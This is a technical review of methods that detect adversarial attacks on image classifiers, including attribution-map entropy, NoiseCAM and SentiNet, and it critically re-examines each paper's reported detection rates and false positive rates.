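Without the clean original, a detector computes a class activation map of the suspect image or reads the activations of some layers, reduces them to one score, and flags the image if the score passes a threshold. To set the threshold, an operator scores clean images the same way and decides how many false alarms to accept. With 1,000 clean images, a threshold just below the tenth-highest score flags ten of them, a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The operator doesn't need attacked images for this step, but does need them to measure the true positive rate.

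Lowering a detector's threshold raises both its true positive rate and its false positive rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the first against the second for every threshold. The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A detector with a high AUC can still miss many attacks at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, because the AUC also covers thresholds whose false positive rates are too high for practical use.

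### The spatial entropy of a response map

Amirian and colleagues turned their observation that attacked images produce a broader response into a score. The work is older than its 2022 date suggests, since a conference version appeared in 2018. They take the activations of VGG19's last convolutional layer and send them back to the pixels with guided backpropagation. The calculation starts from activations rather than from a logit, so the operator does not have to choose a class. They then convert the map to greyscale, compute the entropy of each patch of 3 by 3 pixels, and average over all $K$ patches:

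$$S_k = -\sum_v h_k(v)\,\log_2 h_k(v), \qquad \bar S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k S_k$$

Here $h_k(v)$ is the share of pixels in patch $k$ with grey value $v$. The printed formula could also mean that $h_k$ contains the grey values themselves, scaled to sum to one. A flat patch would then have the highest possible entropy instead of the lowest. The example below uses the first reading, which gives an empty background a score of zero.

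In a flat patch, all nine pixels have the same value, so the entropy is 0. In a varied patch, three pixels might have the value 0, three the value 40, two the value 90 and one the value 200. The shares are then 1/3, 1/3, 2/9 and 1/9, which give an entropy of about 1.89 bits. The maximum, with nine different values, is 3.17 bits. If 20 of 100 patches are varied like this and the rest are flat, the average is 0.38. If an attack broadens the response so that 35 patches are varied, the average rises to 0.66, and a threshold of 0.5 separates the two images.

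Entropy does not depend on how bright the pixels are. Replacing the values 0, 40, 90 and 200 with 0, 1, 2 and 3 leaves the entropy at 1.89. Faint speckle can therefore raise the score as much as a strong response over the same area.

Amirian and colleagues tested the detector on the ImageNet validation set with five attacks. The gradient attack lowers the true label's probability in a single step, and the boundary attack starts from an image with a wrong label and moves it towards the original.

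| Attack | Images | Attack success | Detected at 1% false positives | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 50,014 | 92.5% | 95.4% | 97.4% | 98.3% |
| Gradient attack | 50,014 | 49.9% | 92.2% | 95.4% | 96.9% |
| One pixel | 50,014 | 62.0% | 91.7% | 95.1% | 96.6% |
| DeepFool | 47,858 | 60.6% | 93.6% | 96.3% | 97.6% |
| Boundary attack | 4,013 | 94.0% | 93.4% | 96.0% | 97.2% |

The mean AUC is 0.990. Amirian and colleagues report that the detector caught 97.9 per cent of attacked images and that 92.0 per cent of flagged images were attacked. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the false positive rate would be about 8.5 per cent, so the threshold behind these figures is much looser than the one in the 1 per cent column. In practice, the share of flagged images that are attacked also depends on how common attacks are.

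Amirian and colleagues do not specify whether failed attacks count as attacked images. This matters most for the gradient attack, which failed on half the images. If the failures count, the detector must have flagged at least 84 per cent of them to reach 92.2 per cent overall, so it would be detecting perturbations whether or not they caused an error. If the failures don't count, the 92.2 per cent figure covers only about 25,000 images and does not show how the detector treats a perturbed image that keeps its label.

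They suggest that the detector works best against attacks that change the network's confidence most, such as FGSM and the boundary attack. Their results only partly support this, because the detector caught slightly more DeepFool images than boundary-attack images at all three false positive rates, although DeepFool gave the wrong label less confidence on average (0.45 against 0.58). The boundary attack was slow to run, so they used the first 4,013 images in order of class, which cover only about 80 of the 1,000 classes.

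They don't mention using separate images to set the threshold. With a single score and some 50,000 clean images, setting and testing the threshold on the same images would hardly inflate the result. Photographs from another source are a bigger concern, because their maps could have a different average entropy even without an attack.

### Does the map have to be faithful?

Guided backpropagation failed the sanity checks of Adebayo and colleagues, but it can still help detect attacks, because detection only requires scores that differ between clean and attacked images.

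A detector can catch some attacks without using the network. In *SpectralDefense*, Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) trained a simple classifier on the frequencies in the image. On CIFAR-10, it distinguished clean images from FGSM images with 98.1 per cent accuracy and from PGD images with 93.6 per cent. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, accuracy was 54.7 per cent, where guessing would give 50. A high detection rate for FGSM is therefore weak evidence that a map reveals anything about the network.

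The one-pixel result of Amirian and colleagues is harder to explain without the network. If a detector computed the entropy of the photograph instead of the response map, changing one pixel in a 224 by 224 image could move the average entropy by at most about 0.0006, which is too little to stand out from the differences between ordinary photographs. If their detector caught 91.7 per cent of the one-pixel attacks, the network must have spread the effect of that pixel over a larger part of the map. Repeating the test with random weights would show whether this requires a trained network.

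Faithfulness matters more once a person looks at the flagged map. Amirian and colleagues describe their method as human-interpretable. An analyst can see that a response has become broader, but the bright areas in a guided backpropagation map don't reliably show which evidence led to the wrong label.

### Adding the map to the image

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map*, compute the Grad-CAM map of the predicted class, add a proportion $\theta$ of it to the image, and classify the result. The detector flags the image if the label changes, without comparing maps. They reason that the map of a clean image highlights the object that supports its label, so emphasising that object should not change the label, whereas the map of an attacked image is less stable.

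They also add what they call noise to the image, by either swapping the red and blue channels or subtracting the average colour. Both changes are meant to disrupt the perturbation while leaving the object's outline intact. The table gives percentages for VGG-16 on ImageNet, and the false positive rate is the share of clean images that lost their original label. Feature squeezing, an earlier detector, reduces the colour depth and smooths the image before comparing predictions.

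| Change to the image | $\theta$ | False positives | FGSM detected | Carlini-Wagner detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map only | 0.1 | 5.2 | 18.4 | 30.4 |
| Map only | 0.5 | 30.5 | 68.4 | 76.8 |
| Channel swap only | 0 | 5.2 | 70.7 | 53.6 |
| Channel swap and map | 0.1 | 5.7 | 69.5 | 47.8 |
| Channel swap and map | 0.5 | 21.3 | 81.0 | 79.7 |
| Mean subtraction only | 0 | 6.3 | 82.8 | 63.8 |
| Mean subtraction and map | 0.1 | 6.3 | 82.8 | 69.6 |
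| Feature squeezing | – | 21.4 | 50.6 | 91.5 |

At low false positive rates, the map contributed little. Adding it to mean subtraction raised detection of the Carlini-Wagner attack by 5.8 points and did not change detection of FGSM. Adding it to the channel swap lowered detection of both attacks. Most of the benefit came from these colour changes alone.

Ye and colleagues claim that their detection rate is generally above 80 per cent, but no setting reached that for the Carlini-Wagner attack on either VGG-16 or ResNet-50. They recommend $\theta = 0.1$ and compare it with feature squeezing at a much higher false positive rate. The comparison is fairer with the channel swap at $\theta = 0.5$, because the false positive rates are almost equal. At that setting, their detector was clearly better than feature squeezing against FGSM but clearly worse against the Carlini-Wagner attack.

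The experiment has no control for the position of the map. A large overlay could change the label just by covering part of a fragile perturbation. Adding the map of a different image would show whether the map has to match the image. Ye and colleagues left out their CIFAR-10 results because maps of such small images were poor and made detection difficult.

### The spread of attribution scores

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, measure how widely the contributions of individual input values vary. They set one value $i$ to zero at a time and record how far the probability of the predicted class $c$ falls:

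$$\phi_i(x) = p_c(x) - p_c(x_{(i)})$$

The score is the interquartile range of all these contributions, which is the distance between their 25th and 75th percentiles. On CIFAR-10, most images attacked with the Carlini-Wagner method had a wider spread than an arbitrary clean image. Yang and colleagues conjecture that attacks push images into an unstable region near the boundary between classes.

Softmax could explain part of this. In a two-class network, if removing a pixel narrows the gap between the logits by 0.1, the predicted class's probability falls by about 0.025 when it starts at 50 per cent, but by only about 0.001 when it starts at 99 per cent. The same change in evidence therefore produces a much wider spread when the network is undecided. The score may partly measure low confidence, which an operator can read directly from the output.

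The score also failed when the attacks varied in confidence, so Yang and colleagues extended it to units in intermediate layers. They compute the spread of contributions to each unit and combine these spreads using logistic regression, with weights learned from attacked and clean images. The extension requires no further runs because the masked images already pass through these layers. But the basic method takes a lot of computation, since it needs a masked copy of the image for each input value, and a CIFAR image has 3,072 of them.

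They tested this version on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using 1,000 attacked and 1,000 clean images per attack for training and the same numbers for testing. At a false positive rate of 10 per cent, it caught more than 95 per cent of the examples from most attacks. Two stricter tests on CIFAR-10 gave less uniform results:

| Training attack | Test attack | AUC | Detected at 1% false positives | At 10% |
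|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, mixed confidence | Same, mixed confidence | 0.840 | 25% | 59% |
| Carlini-Wagner, mixed confidence | Same, low confidence | 0.711 | 12% | 34% |
| Carlini-Wagner, mixed confidence | Same, high confidence | 0.988 | 87% | 97% |
| Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | 0.992 | 72% | 99% |
| Carlini-Wagner | PGD | 0.879 | 21% | 65% |
| Carlini-Wagner | FGSM | 0.796 | 4% | 37% |

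The detector usually did better than the three others it was compared with, but its mixed-confidence results are too weak for it to serve as the only defence. It transferred well from the Carlini-Wagner attack to DeepFool, which also keeps the total change small, but poorly to FGSM. Against JSMA, an attack that changes few pixels, it had an AUC of 0.984 but detected only 45 per cent of attacks at a 1 per cent false-positive rate.

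Yang and colleagues report that leave-one-out scores detected attacks better than any other attribution method they tried, including integrated gradients. Leave-one-out directly measures the effect of removing an input value, so it reflects the classifier's behaviour more faithfully. The result does not prove that this faithfulness caused the advantage, because the methods differ in other ways too.

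### Nearest neighbours in a hidden layer

A detector can also use activations directly, without a class activation map. In *Detecting adversarial example attacks to deep neural networks*, Carrara, Falchi and colleagues (2017) check whether an image's hidden activations resemble those of training images with the predicted label. They use OverFeat, an early ImageNet classifier whose last pooling layer produces 1,024 feature maps of 6 by 6 cells. They average each map to get 1,024 numbers, reduce these to 256 with principal component analysis, and rescale them to equal variance.

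The detector finds the 1,000 training images nearest to the suspect image in this space. Let $d_i$ be the distance to neighbour $i$ and $c_i$ its label. The score for the predicted class $c$ is

$$s(c) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c]}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{d_i^2}$$

A low score may indicate an attack. If all neighbours were equally distant and only two of the 1,000 had the predicted label, the score would be 0.002. An attacked image of a spaniel, labelled "bullfrog" by the network, might still have mostly images of dogs as neighbours. Carrara and colleagues expected this because the attack is designed to change the final label, not the hidden representation. Xu and colleagues found that object units do change under attack, so the detector relies on the representation changing less than the label.

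They tested 1,000 correctly classified photographs, 1,000 FGSM examples and 992 examples made with the original method of Szegedy and colleagues, after discarding eight failed attacks. At the threshold where missed attacks and false alarms were equally common, accuracy was 83.5 per cent for FGSM and 86.5 per cent for the Szegedy method. Without the reduction and rescaling, it was about 70 per cent. A threshold of about 0.002 caught more than 40 per cent of the FGSM examples and more than 50 per cent of the Szegedy examples, while flagging fewer than 2 per cent of the correctly classified photographs. It also flagged about 10 per cent of photographs that the network had misclassified without an attack.

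The attacks that were hardest to detect often changed the label to a similar class. One changed "wine bottle" to "pop bottle", and the image's neighbours naturally included many pop bottles. Attacks from a mushroom to a dog breed or from a knee pad to a punching bag were among the easiest to detect. Because Carrara and colleagues chose the target labels at random, most targets were probably quite different from the original class. Attacks that deliberately target a similar class might be harder to detect.

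### Histograms and frequencies of feature maps

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Pertigkiozoglou and Maragos (2018) make a histogram of the activation values in each feature map of the first convolutional layer. They pass the histograms to a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between clean and attacked images. After training on iterative FGSM examples, the classifier detected 96.5 per cent of new examples of that attack and 96.6 per cent of DeepFool examples. They tested it on LeNet, a small network, using the handwritten digits of MNIST, whose plain backgrounds probably make a perturbation easy to find.

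Ordinary noise made the detector much less reliable. When Pertigkiozoglou and Maragos added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 15 to the images, the detection rate for iterative FGSM fell to 74.9 per cent. Judging by their figures, the false positive rate rose from about 2 to 19 per cent. They then added histograms of a second version of each image, changed slightly to increase confidence in its predicted label. This raised detection under noise to 87.2 per cent, with about 15 per cent false positives, but made results without noise slightly worse.

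Harder and colleagues describe each feature map by its frequencies. The discrete Fourier transform writes a grid of $N$ by $N$ values as a sum of waves:

$$\mathcal F(l,k) = \sum_{n,m=0}^{N-1} e^{-2\pi i\,(lm+kn)/N}\,A(m,n)$$

Each Fourier coefficient is a complex number whose magnitude gives the strength of a wave and whose phase gives its position. For a row of four activations, 8, 1, 1 and 1, the magnitudes are 11, 7, 7 and 7. Moving the 8 to the next cell changes the phases but not the magnitudes. Adding 0.5 to the first and third cells of the original row and subtracting 0.5 from the other two raises only the third magnitude, from 7 to 9. A small regular change spread over many cells can therefore become a larger change in one coefficient.

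For each attack, they trained a separate logistic regression detector on the magnitudes or phases from six layers of VGG-16. They used about 8,000 pairs of clean and successfully attacked images from CIFAR-10 and 7,000 from CIFAR-100, and held back a fifth for testing. The table compares the AUC with that of two earlier detectors. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how distances to neighbouring activations grow, and the Mahalanobis detector measures the distance to the typical activations of a class.

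| Detector | PGD, CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner, CIFAR-10 | PGD, CIFAR-100 | Carlini-Wagner, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 0.900 | 0.853 | 0.869 | 0.672 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.986 | 0.846 | 0.821 | 0.947 |
| Image magnitudes | 0.979 | 0.561 | 0.951 | 0.546 |
| Feature-map magnitudes | 0.999 | 0.777 | 0.997 | 0.930 |
| Feature-map phases | 0.996 | 0.933 | 0.976 | 0.840 |

Detectors that used the frequencies of feature maps worked much better against the Carlini-Wagner attack than those that used the frequencies of the image. But phases worked better on CIFAR-10 and magnitudes on CIFAR-100, so neither is a safe general choice. For the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool on CIFAR-100, Harder and colleagues also limited the detector to the last activation layer and replaced logistic regression with a support vector machine. An operator who does not know the attack could not make these choices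 in advance.

Testing groups of layers separately shows where each attack becomes detectable. For iterative FGSM, magnitudes from the image and first layer gave an AUC of 0.975. For DeepFool, the same magnitudes gave only 0.621, while those from the last layers gave 0.948, which is consistent with the attack's effect growing with depth. The six-layer magnitude detector reached 0.803 on DeepFool, less than the last layers alone. The early layers may have added more noise than information, since two of them supply 131,072 numbers per image and the training set had fewer than 13,000 images.

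Harder and colleagues conclude that attacks mainly affect middle frequencies, because they detected iterative FGSM far better from the middle bands of the image's spectrum than from the outer ones. This conclusion depends on how they ordered the spectrum. In the formula above, the highest frequencies are in the middle of the index range and low frequencies are at both ends. If they divided the bands by this index, their result suggests that attacks mainly affect high frequencies instead.

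The detectors also varied in how well they handled an attack they weren't trained on. One trained on the phases of Carlini-Wagner examples had an AUC of 0.909 on DeepFool. One trained on the magnitudes had an AUC of 0.331, so it usually gave clean images higher attack scores than attacked ones. Harder and colleagues tested transfer only between similar attacks and left adaptive attacks an open question.

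### Strengthening facial features

*Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025) re-examines AmI ("Attacks Meet Interpretability"), a 2018 detector that protects VGG-Face, a network that recognises people. AmI identifies units that respond to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. It then makes a second version of the network in which these units are stronger and the others weaker, and flags an image if the two versions name different people. The assumption is that a correct answer should rely on features that humans understand.

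If $v$ is the activation of a facial-feature unit, $v_{\min}$ the minimum and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of such activations, the new value is

$$v' = \epsilon v + \Big(1 - e^{-(v-v_{\min})/(\beta\sigma)}\Big)v$$

By default, $\epsilon$ is 1.15 and $\beta$ is 60. An activation two standard deviations above the minimum then grows by 18 per cent. With $\beta = 5$, it grows by 48 per cent, so a smaller $\beta$ changes the network more.

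Ma and Ye ran the published code on FGSM, iterative FGSM, and four targeted attacks, two that add a patch to the face and two that add a pair of glasses. They could not reproduce the claimed detection rates with the default $\beta$.

| Attack | Claimed in 2018 | Measured, $\beta = 60$ | $\beta$ that gives the claimed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, "first" | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, "next" | 98% | 40% | 8 |
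| Glasses, "first" | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, "next" | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| Iterative FGSM | 90% | 61% | 14 |

They could match every claimed rate by adjusting $\beta$, but usually needed a different value for each attack, so an operator would have to know the attack before choosing $\beta$. The original test also contained only attacked images, so it could not measure how many false alarms a given $\beta$ caused.

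The results also varied with the software. AmI detected none of four attacked faces on Linux with Caffe, two of four on a Mac with PyTorch, and two of three on Windows with PyTorch. These samples are too small to compare the systems, and VGG-Face itself sometimes gave different predictions in different frameworks. But they do show that anyone who installs the detector on a different setup needs to test it again.

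Ma and Ye then made 6,705 images with the Carlini-Wagner attack. With $\beta = 5$, AmI flagged all 1,320 images that had fooled VGG-Face, but also 4,948 (92 per cent) of the 5,385 that had not. This stronger setting changed the network's answer for almost every image, so a flag carried little information. Their separate claim of a 100 per cent detection rate at this setting rests on three images that AmI had missed with the default $\beta$.

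The run with the default value covered only 4,264 images. Ma and Ye describe these as successful attacks, but 4,251 of them kept the correct label. AmI detected ten of the other 13, but 13 images are far too few to give a reliable detection rate.

Ma and Ye count a flag on a failed attack as a false positive because VGG-Face still identified the person correctly. An operator who wants to detect any tampering might count it as a success. Running AmI with $\beta = 5$ on unmodified faces would show whether it responds to the perturbation or flags nearly every face.

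## Combining several maps to detect an attack

A second class activation map can reveal an attack that the first one misses. For example, when an attack on the toy network raises channel 2 from 4 to 7, the Eigen-CAM map still peaks at the top left, but the Grad-CAM map of the new label, "cat", peaks at the bottom right. A detector could detect this disagreement without the original, unperturbed image.

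But a clean photograph of a cat could also produce activations of 8 and 7, in which case the disagreement between the maps would be harmless. Any detector that combines maps has this problem, because maps of different objects, classes or methods also differ on clean images. Researchers have combined maps across the objects in a picture, weighting rules, classes and methods.

### One map for each object

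In a photograph with several objects, the map of the predicted class may cover only one of them. An attack might also change the evidence for the others, which a separate map for each object could reveal. Almuflih, Vyas and colleagues (2022) propose such a detector in *Novel Exploit Feature-Map-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*. Their "exploit feature-map" merges the separate maps for all the objects into one.

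To find the region that supports an object, they delete parts of the image with a mask $m$, which gives every pixel $u$ a value between 0 and 1. Fong and Vedaldi used such a mask in 2017 to explain the answers of image classifiers. It can delete a region in three ways:

$$\Phi(x_0; m)(u) = \begin{cases} m(u)\,x_0(u) + (1-m(u))\,\mu_0 & \text{constant} \\ m(u)\,x_0(u) + (1-m(u))\,n(u) & \text{noise} \\ \int g_{\sigma_0 m(u)}(v-u)\,x_0(v)\,dv & \text{blur} \end{cases}$$

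Here $x_0$ is the image, $\mu_0$ its average colour, $n$ random noise and $g$ a Gaussian blur with a maximum width of $\sigma_0 = 10$. If a pixel has the value 200 and the average is 120, a mask value of 1 keeps the 200, 0 replaces it with 120, and 0.25 gives 140. A mask value of 1 leaves the pixel unchanged in the other two formulas, but gives the strongest blur in the blur formula as printed. The method searches for the smallest deletion that stops the network from recognising the object.

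Almuflih and colleagues do not specify how they merge the maps, and this choice can determine whether a detector registers a clear change or none. Suppose the maps of a dog and a cup peak at 8 and 3 in different cells, and an attack changes these peaks to 5 and 6. Adding the maps cell by cell preserves both changes. The total stays at 11, but the highest value falls from 8 to 6. If the program first divides each map by its own maximum, both peaks in the merged map are 1 before and after the attack. Intersecting the maps gives an empty map both times.

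They also give no threshold for flagging an image and no false positive rate. Their main evidence is a comparison with eight other methods on 50 samples:

| Method | Average time (seconds) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Image transformation | 540 | 36.6% |
| Discretisation | 630 | 38.9% |
| Spectral defence | 720 | 26.2% |
| Smooth guided | 840 | 66.4% |
| Guided-CAM | 960 | 48% |
| BlurNet | 870 | 36% |
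| Inverted representation | 660 | 76% |
| Guided backpropagation | 720 | 46.8% |
| Exploit feature-map | 620 | 28.42% |

Almuflih and colleagues write that existing techniques have an error rate of at least 40 per cent, but four of the eight techniques in their own table have lower rates. Spectral defence, the frequency-based detector of Harder and colleagues, did better than the exploit feature-map. Almuflih and colleagues also write that their method takes less than eight to nine minutes, but its time of 620 seconds is more than ten minutes.

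It is unclear what the error rate of 28.42 per cent measures. With 50 images, the share of wrong answers must be a multiple of 2 per cent, which 28.42 is not. The printed formula divides the difference between an observed and an expected value by the expected value, so it may measure something else. If the figure is close to the share of images with wrong answers, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 16 to 41 per cent. That range includes the error rates of all four methods below 40 per cent, and the difference from spectral defence is about one image.

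Some of the comparisons also need a decision rule that Almuflih and colleagues don't provide. For example, guided backpropagation produces a map but does not classify an image as clean or attacked. Almuflih and colleagues name FGSM, DeepFool, PGD and BPDA (an attack on defences that block gradients), but don't report results for each attack separately. They compare maps of a car tyre by eye and judge that only theirs reveals the attack. None of this shows that a map per object detects more attacks than a single map. To test that, they would have to run both versions on the same clean and attacked images and compare true positive rates at an equal false positive rate.

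### Subtracting one weighting rule from another

Grad-CAM++ gives a channel the same weight at every position, while LayerCAM weights each cell by its own gradient. NoiseCAM, a detector by Tan and colleagues, subtracts the LayerCAM weight from the Grad-CAM++ weight and applies the difference to the activations:

$$M^{\text{noise}}_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \big(w^c_k - \mathrm{ReLU}(g^{kc}_{ij})\big)\,A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

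Here $c$ is the predicted class, $g$ the gradient of its score, and $w$ the Grad-CAM++ weight without the exponential factor. Suppose two cells have an activation of 4 and the channel weight is 0.5. If the gradient is 0.5 in the first cell and 0 in the second, the noise map is 0 in the first and 2 in the second. The map has large values where a channel is active but contributes little to the predicted class's score.

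Tan and colleagues reason that the Grad-CAM++ map contains class evidence and traces of the perturbation, while the LayerCAM map contains only class evidence. Subtracting the LayerCAM map from the Grad-CAM++ map should therefore leave a noise map of the perturbation. In their example, an attack makes VGG-16 label a space shuttle "lampshade". The noise map shows scattered patterns for the attacked image and is blank for the clean image and for a copy with Gaussian noise.

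But the formula can highlight harmless background. A channel that responds to stripes can be active on both a zebra and a striped curtain behind it. If the gradient is positive on the zebra and zero on the curtain, the formula highlights the curtain even without an attack.

The subtraction can also hide part of an attack. An attack can promote the target label by raising activations in cells where the gradient for that label is positive, and LayerCAM gives these same cells a high weight. With a channel weight of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.8, the difference is negative, so the noise map is 0 whether the attack leaves the activation at 4 or raises it to 7.

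The two weights are also on different scales, because the Grad-CAM++ weight is a sum over the whole grid and the LayerCAM weight belongs to a single cell. In the toy network, the gradient is the same in every cell of a channel, so one might expect the subtraction to leave nothing. The results are different:

| Toy image | Activations | Label | Noise map, top left | Noise map, bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
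| Clean | 8 and 4 | Dog | 0 | 0 |
| Attacked | 6 and 6 | Cat | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Clean, half strength | 4 and 2 | Dog | 0.33 | 0 |
| Clean, double strength | 16 and 8 | Dog | 0 | 0 |

The noise map lights up for the attacked image, but a harmless image with half the activations has an even brighter cell. For a constant positive gradient $g$, a grid of $n$ cells and a total activation of $S$ in the channel, the Grad-CAM++ weight is

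$$w = \frac{n\,g}{2 + gS}$$

This is larger than $g$ whenever $n$ exceeds $2 + gS$. Tan and colleagues apply NoiseCAM to the third convolutional layer of VGG-16, which has 112 by 112 cells. If $gS$ is 10, the Grad-CAM++ weight is about 1,045 times the LayerCAM weight. Subtracting the LayerCAM weight would change almost nothing, and the noise map would be bright on clean images too. Real gradients vary from cell to cell, so the ratio would differ. However, the blank maps in the space shuttle example suggest that the program also rescales the weights.

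Tan and colleagues turn the noise map into a decision using DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups nearby points and ignores isolated ones. They set its radius to 2 and the required number of neighbouring points to 3, and flag an image if DBSCAN finds more than three clusters. Because they count clusters regardless of size, four small specks are enough to flag an image, but a single bright area covering half the picture is not. A local attack that changes only one area could therefore go undetected.

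### A substitute for the clean original

The second detector by Tan and colleagues estimates what the clean image would have looked like and how ordinary noise would change its map. It compresses the suspect image with principal component analysis, keeping 99 per cent of the information, and treats the result as clean and the part removed as noise. It measures the mean and standard deviation of this noise, then generates Gaussian noise with the same values and adds it to the cleaned image, repeating this last step at least 50 times.

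The network then processes the cleaned image and its noisy copies. The detector compares each copy's Grad-CAM map at the first convolutional layer of block 5 with the cleaned image's map to measure how much harmless noise changes it. If the suspect image's map differs from the cleaned image's map by more than that, the detector flags the image. Tan and colleagues call the required difference "sufficient drift" but don't give a number. The median they use in their layer tests would cause far too many false alarms.

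Because the comparison is specific to each image, the detector doesn't need a general description of clean images' maps. Its weakness is the cleaning step. If "information" means variance and the pixel values of a 224 by 224 photograph have a standard deviation of 0.25, the 1 per cent that the compression removes has a sum of squares of about 94, compared with about 2.3 for a perturbation of 1/255 in every value. The removed part would consist mostly of the photograph's own fine detail, and much of the perturbation could remain in the "clean" image.

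Cleaning an image can also change its label. Tan and colleagues blurred the clean, noisy and attacked versions of the space shuttle image, and VGG-16 misclassified all three. They warn that principal component analysis can lower accuracy too. If the cleaned image has a different label from the suspect image, their maps may differ because each shows a different class.

Monitoring a single layer could also miss an attack that has little effect on that layer. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks* (2023), an earlier paper from the same project, reported that some successful attacks compromised few or no layers of VGG-16, judged by the median change under Gaussian noise. It also identified the first layer of block 4 as vulnerable, so an attack might be easier to see there than in block 5.

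Tan and colleagues report that NoiseCAM was more accurate overall than the detector with noisy copies. It caught more attacks but also raised more false alarms. The false alarms are hard to reconcile with their claim that NoiseCAM does not respond to Gaussian noise, because a detector whose map stayed blank for every harmless image would raise none. Stronger attacks had no significant effect on NoiseCAM's performance but slightly lowered the other detector's true positive rate.

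All these attacks targeted VGG-16 and came from DLFuzz, which solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\; \sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i - c + \lambda \sum_j n_j$$

The first part of the DLFuzz objective raises the scores $c_i$ of other classes above the score $c$ of the original one, and the last part raises the activations $n_j$. Some of those activations may contribute nothing to the new label, and NoiseCAM highlights this kind of activity. PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack have no term that raises activations, so they could be harder for NoiseCAM to detect. Running DLFuzz with $\lambda = 0$ would show how much of the detection depends on this extra activity.

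### NoiseCAM on traffic signs

A later evaluation of NoiseCAM was much less favourable. It appeared in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Explainable AI for Adversarial Attack Detection* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that shares an author with the original paper. The evaluation used a small network with three convolutional blocks, which correctly classified 90.3 per cent of clean images on a German traffic sign dataset with 43 classes. In one test, NoiseCAM separated attacked images from clean and noisy ones with an accuracy of 44.0 per cent and an AUC of 0.392, which is worse than chance.

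Pan and colleagues also tested FGSM at four strengths, changing each pixel value by 0.01 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared NoiseCAM with a map that uses only the channel-wide weights and with a detector based on the classifier's confidence. The table shows the range across the four strengths.

| Detector | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NoiseCAM | 0.52–0.53 | 51.8–52.9% |
| Channel-wide map only | 0.50–0.55 | 49.3–49.4% |
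| Classifier confidence | 0.78–0.83 | 57.1–67.1% |

Subtracting the cell-by-cell weights barely helped, and using the classifier's confidence worked better than either map. As FGSM became stronger, NoiseCAM's true positive rate fell from 45.2 to 32.3 per cent. At the highest strength, judging by the reported precision, it also flagged about 26 per cent of the harmless images. The confidence detector caught more than 90 per cent of attacks at every strength but, judging by its accuracy, also flagged more than half of the harmless images. Pan and colleagues set the thresholds from images with Gaussian noise. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, so the AUC, which doesn't depend on a single threshold, gives a fairer comparison.

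The results also varied by traffic sign. At the highest strength, NoiseCAM's AUC was between about 0.73 and 0.76 for "no passing", the 60 km/h limit and the ban on vehicles over 3.5 tonnes. It was around 0.35 or lower for the 20 km/h limit, "road work" and "keep left". Pan and colleagues suggest that bold, simple signs produce more stable maps, and that the network gets too little training on rare signs. The simple design of "keep left" doesn't fit the first explanation well.

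This experiment differs from the original in several ways. The images are only 32 by 32 pixels, the network is much shallower than VGG-16, and the score measures how concentrated the noise map is instead of counting clusters. The printed Grad-CAM++ formula also differs from the original. NoiseCAM may therefore still work on large photographs, but the near-chance results show that it does not carry over easily to a new network, dataset and attack.

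### Subtracting the maps of other classes

An adversarial patch usually leaves the original object visible. The map of the predicted class can cover both the patch and the object, so it is hard to tell which one causes the label. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) uses the maps of other classes to separate the patch from the object, and then tests the suspicious region on other images.

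To find other classes that might be present, SentiNet divides the image into segments, classifies each segment separately and keeps the two classes with the highest confidence, excluding the predicted class. It then computes a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and each of these two, and turns every map into a mask by keeping the cells above 15 per cent of the maximum. Finally, it subtracts each of the other masks from the predicted class's mask.

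In an example from Chou and colleagues, a face recognition network misidentifies a person because of a small square in the corner of the image. The mask of the predicted person covers both the square and the face. Subtracting the mask of another proposed class removes the face and leaves the square. The subtraction could remove part of a patch if the patch contains evidence for that other class, so SentiNet also keeps the original mask.

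Clean photographs also have regions that strongly support their label, so the region alone does not show whether someone has attacked the image. To check, SentiNet pastes the region onto 100 clean test images and counts how many the network then gives the suspect image's label. A "toaster" patch designed to work on any photograph should change most of the labels to "toaster", while an ordinary object should change only a few.

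A large region can change a label just by covering the object underneath. To allow for this, SentiNet fills the same region with random noise, pastes it onto the test images and records the network's average confidence. Suppose one region changes the label of 90 images, and the average confidence with noise in its place is 0.8. The region's content probably caused the changes, because confidence stayed high when noise covered the same area. If another region changes 60 labels but confidence with noise is only 0.2, covering part of each image could explain much of the effect. SentiNet fits a curve around the results for clean images and flags images that fall too far outside it, so it needs no attacked images for training.

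Chou and colleagues tested three kinds of attack. The "toaster" patch from *Adversarial Patch* fools an ordinary network. The other two require an attacker to tamper with the network beforehand. For the trojan trigger, the attacker changes the weights so that a small square makes the network classify the image as a particular person. For the backdoor, the attacker adds training images of a stop sign with a yellow flower, labeled as a warning sign.

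| Attack | Network | Detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan trigger | VGG-16, faces | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Backdoor | Faster R-CNN, road signs | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| One patch | VGG-16, ImageNet | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| Two patches | VGG-16, ImageNet | 99.2% | 4.8% |
| Printed patch | VGG-16, video of a banana | 93.7% | 9.8% |

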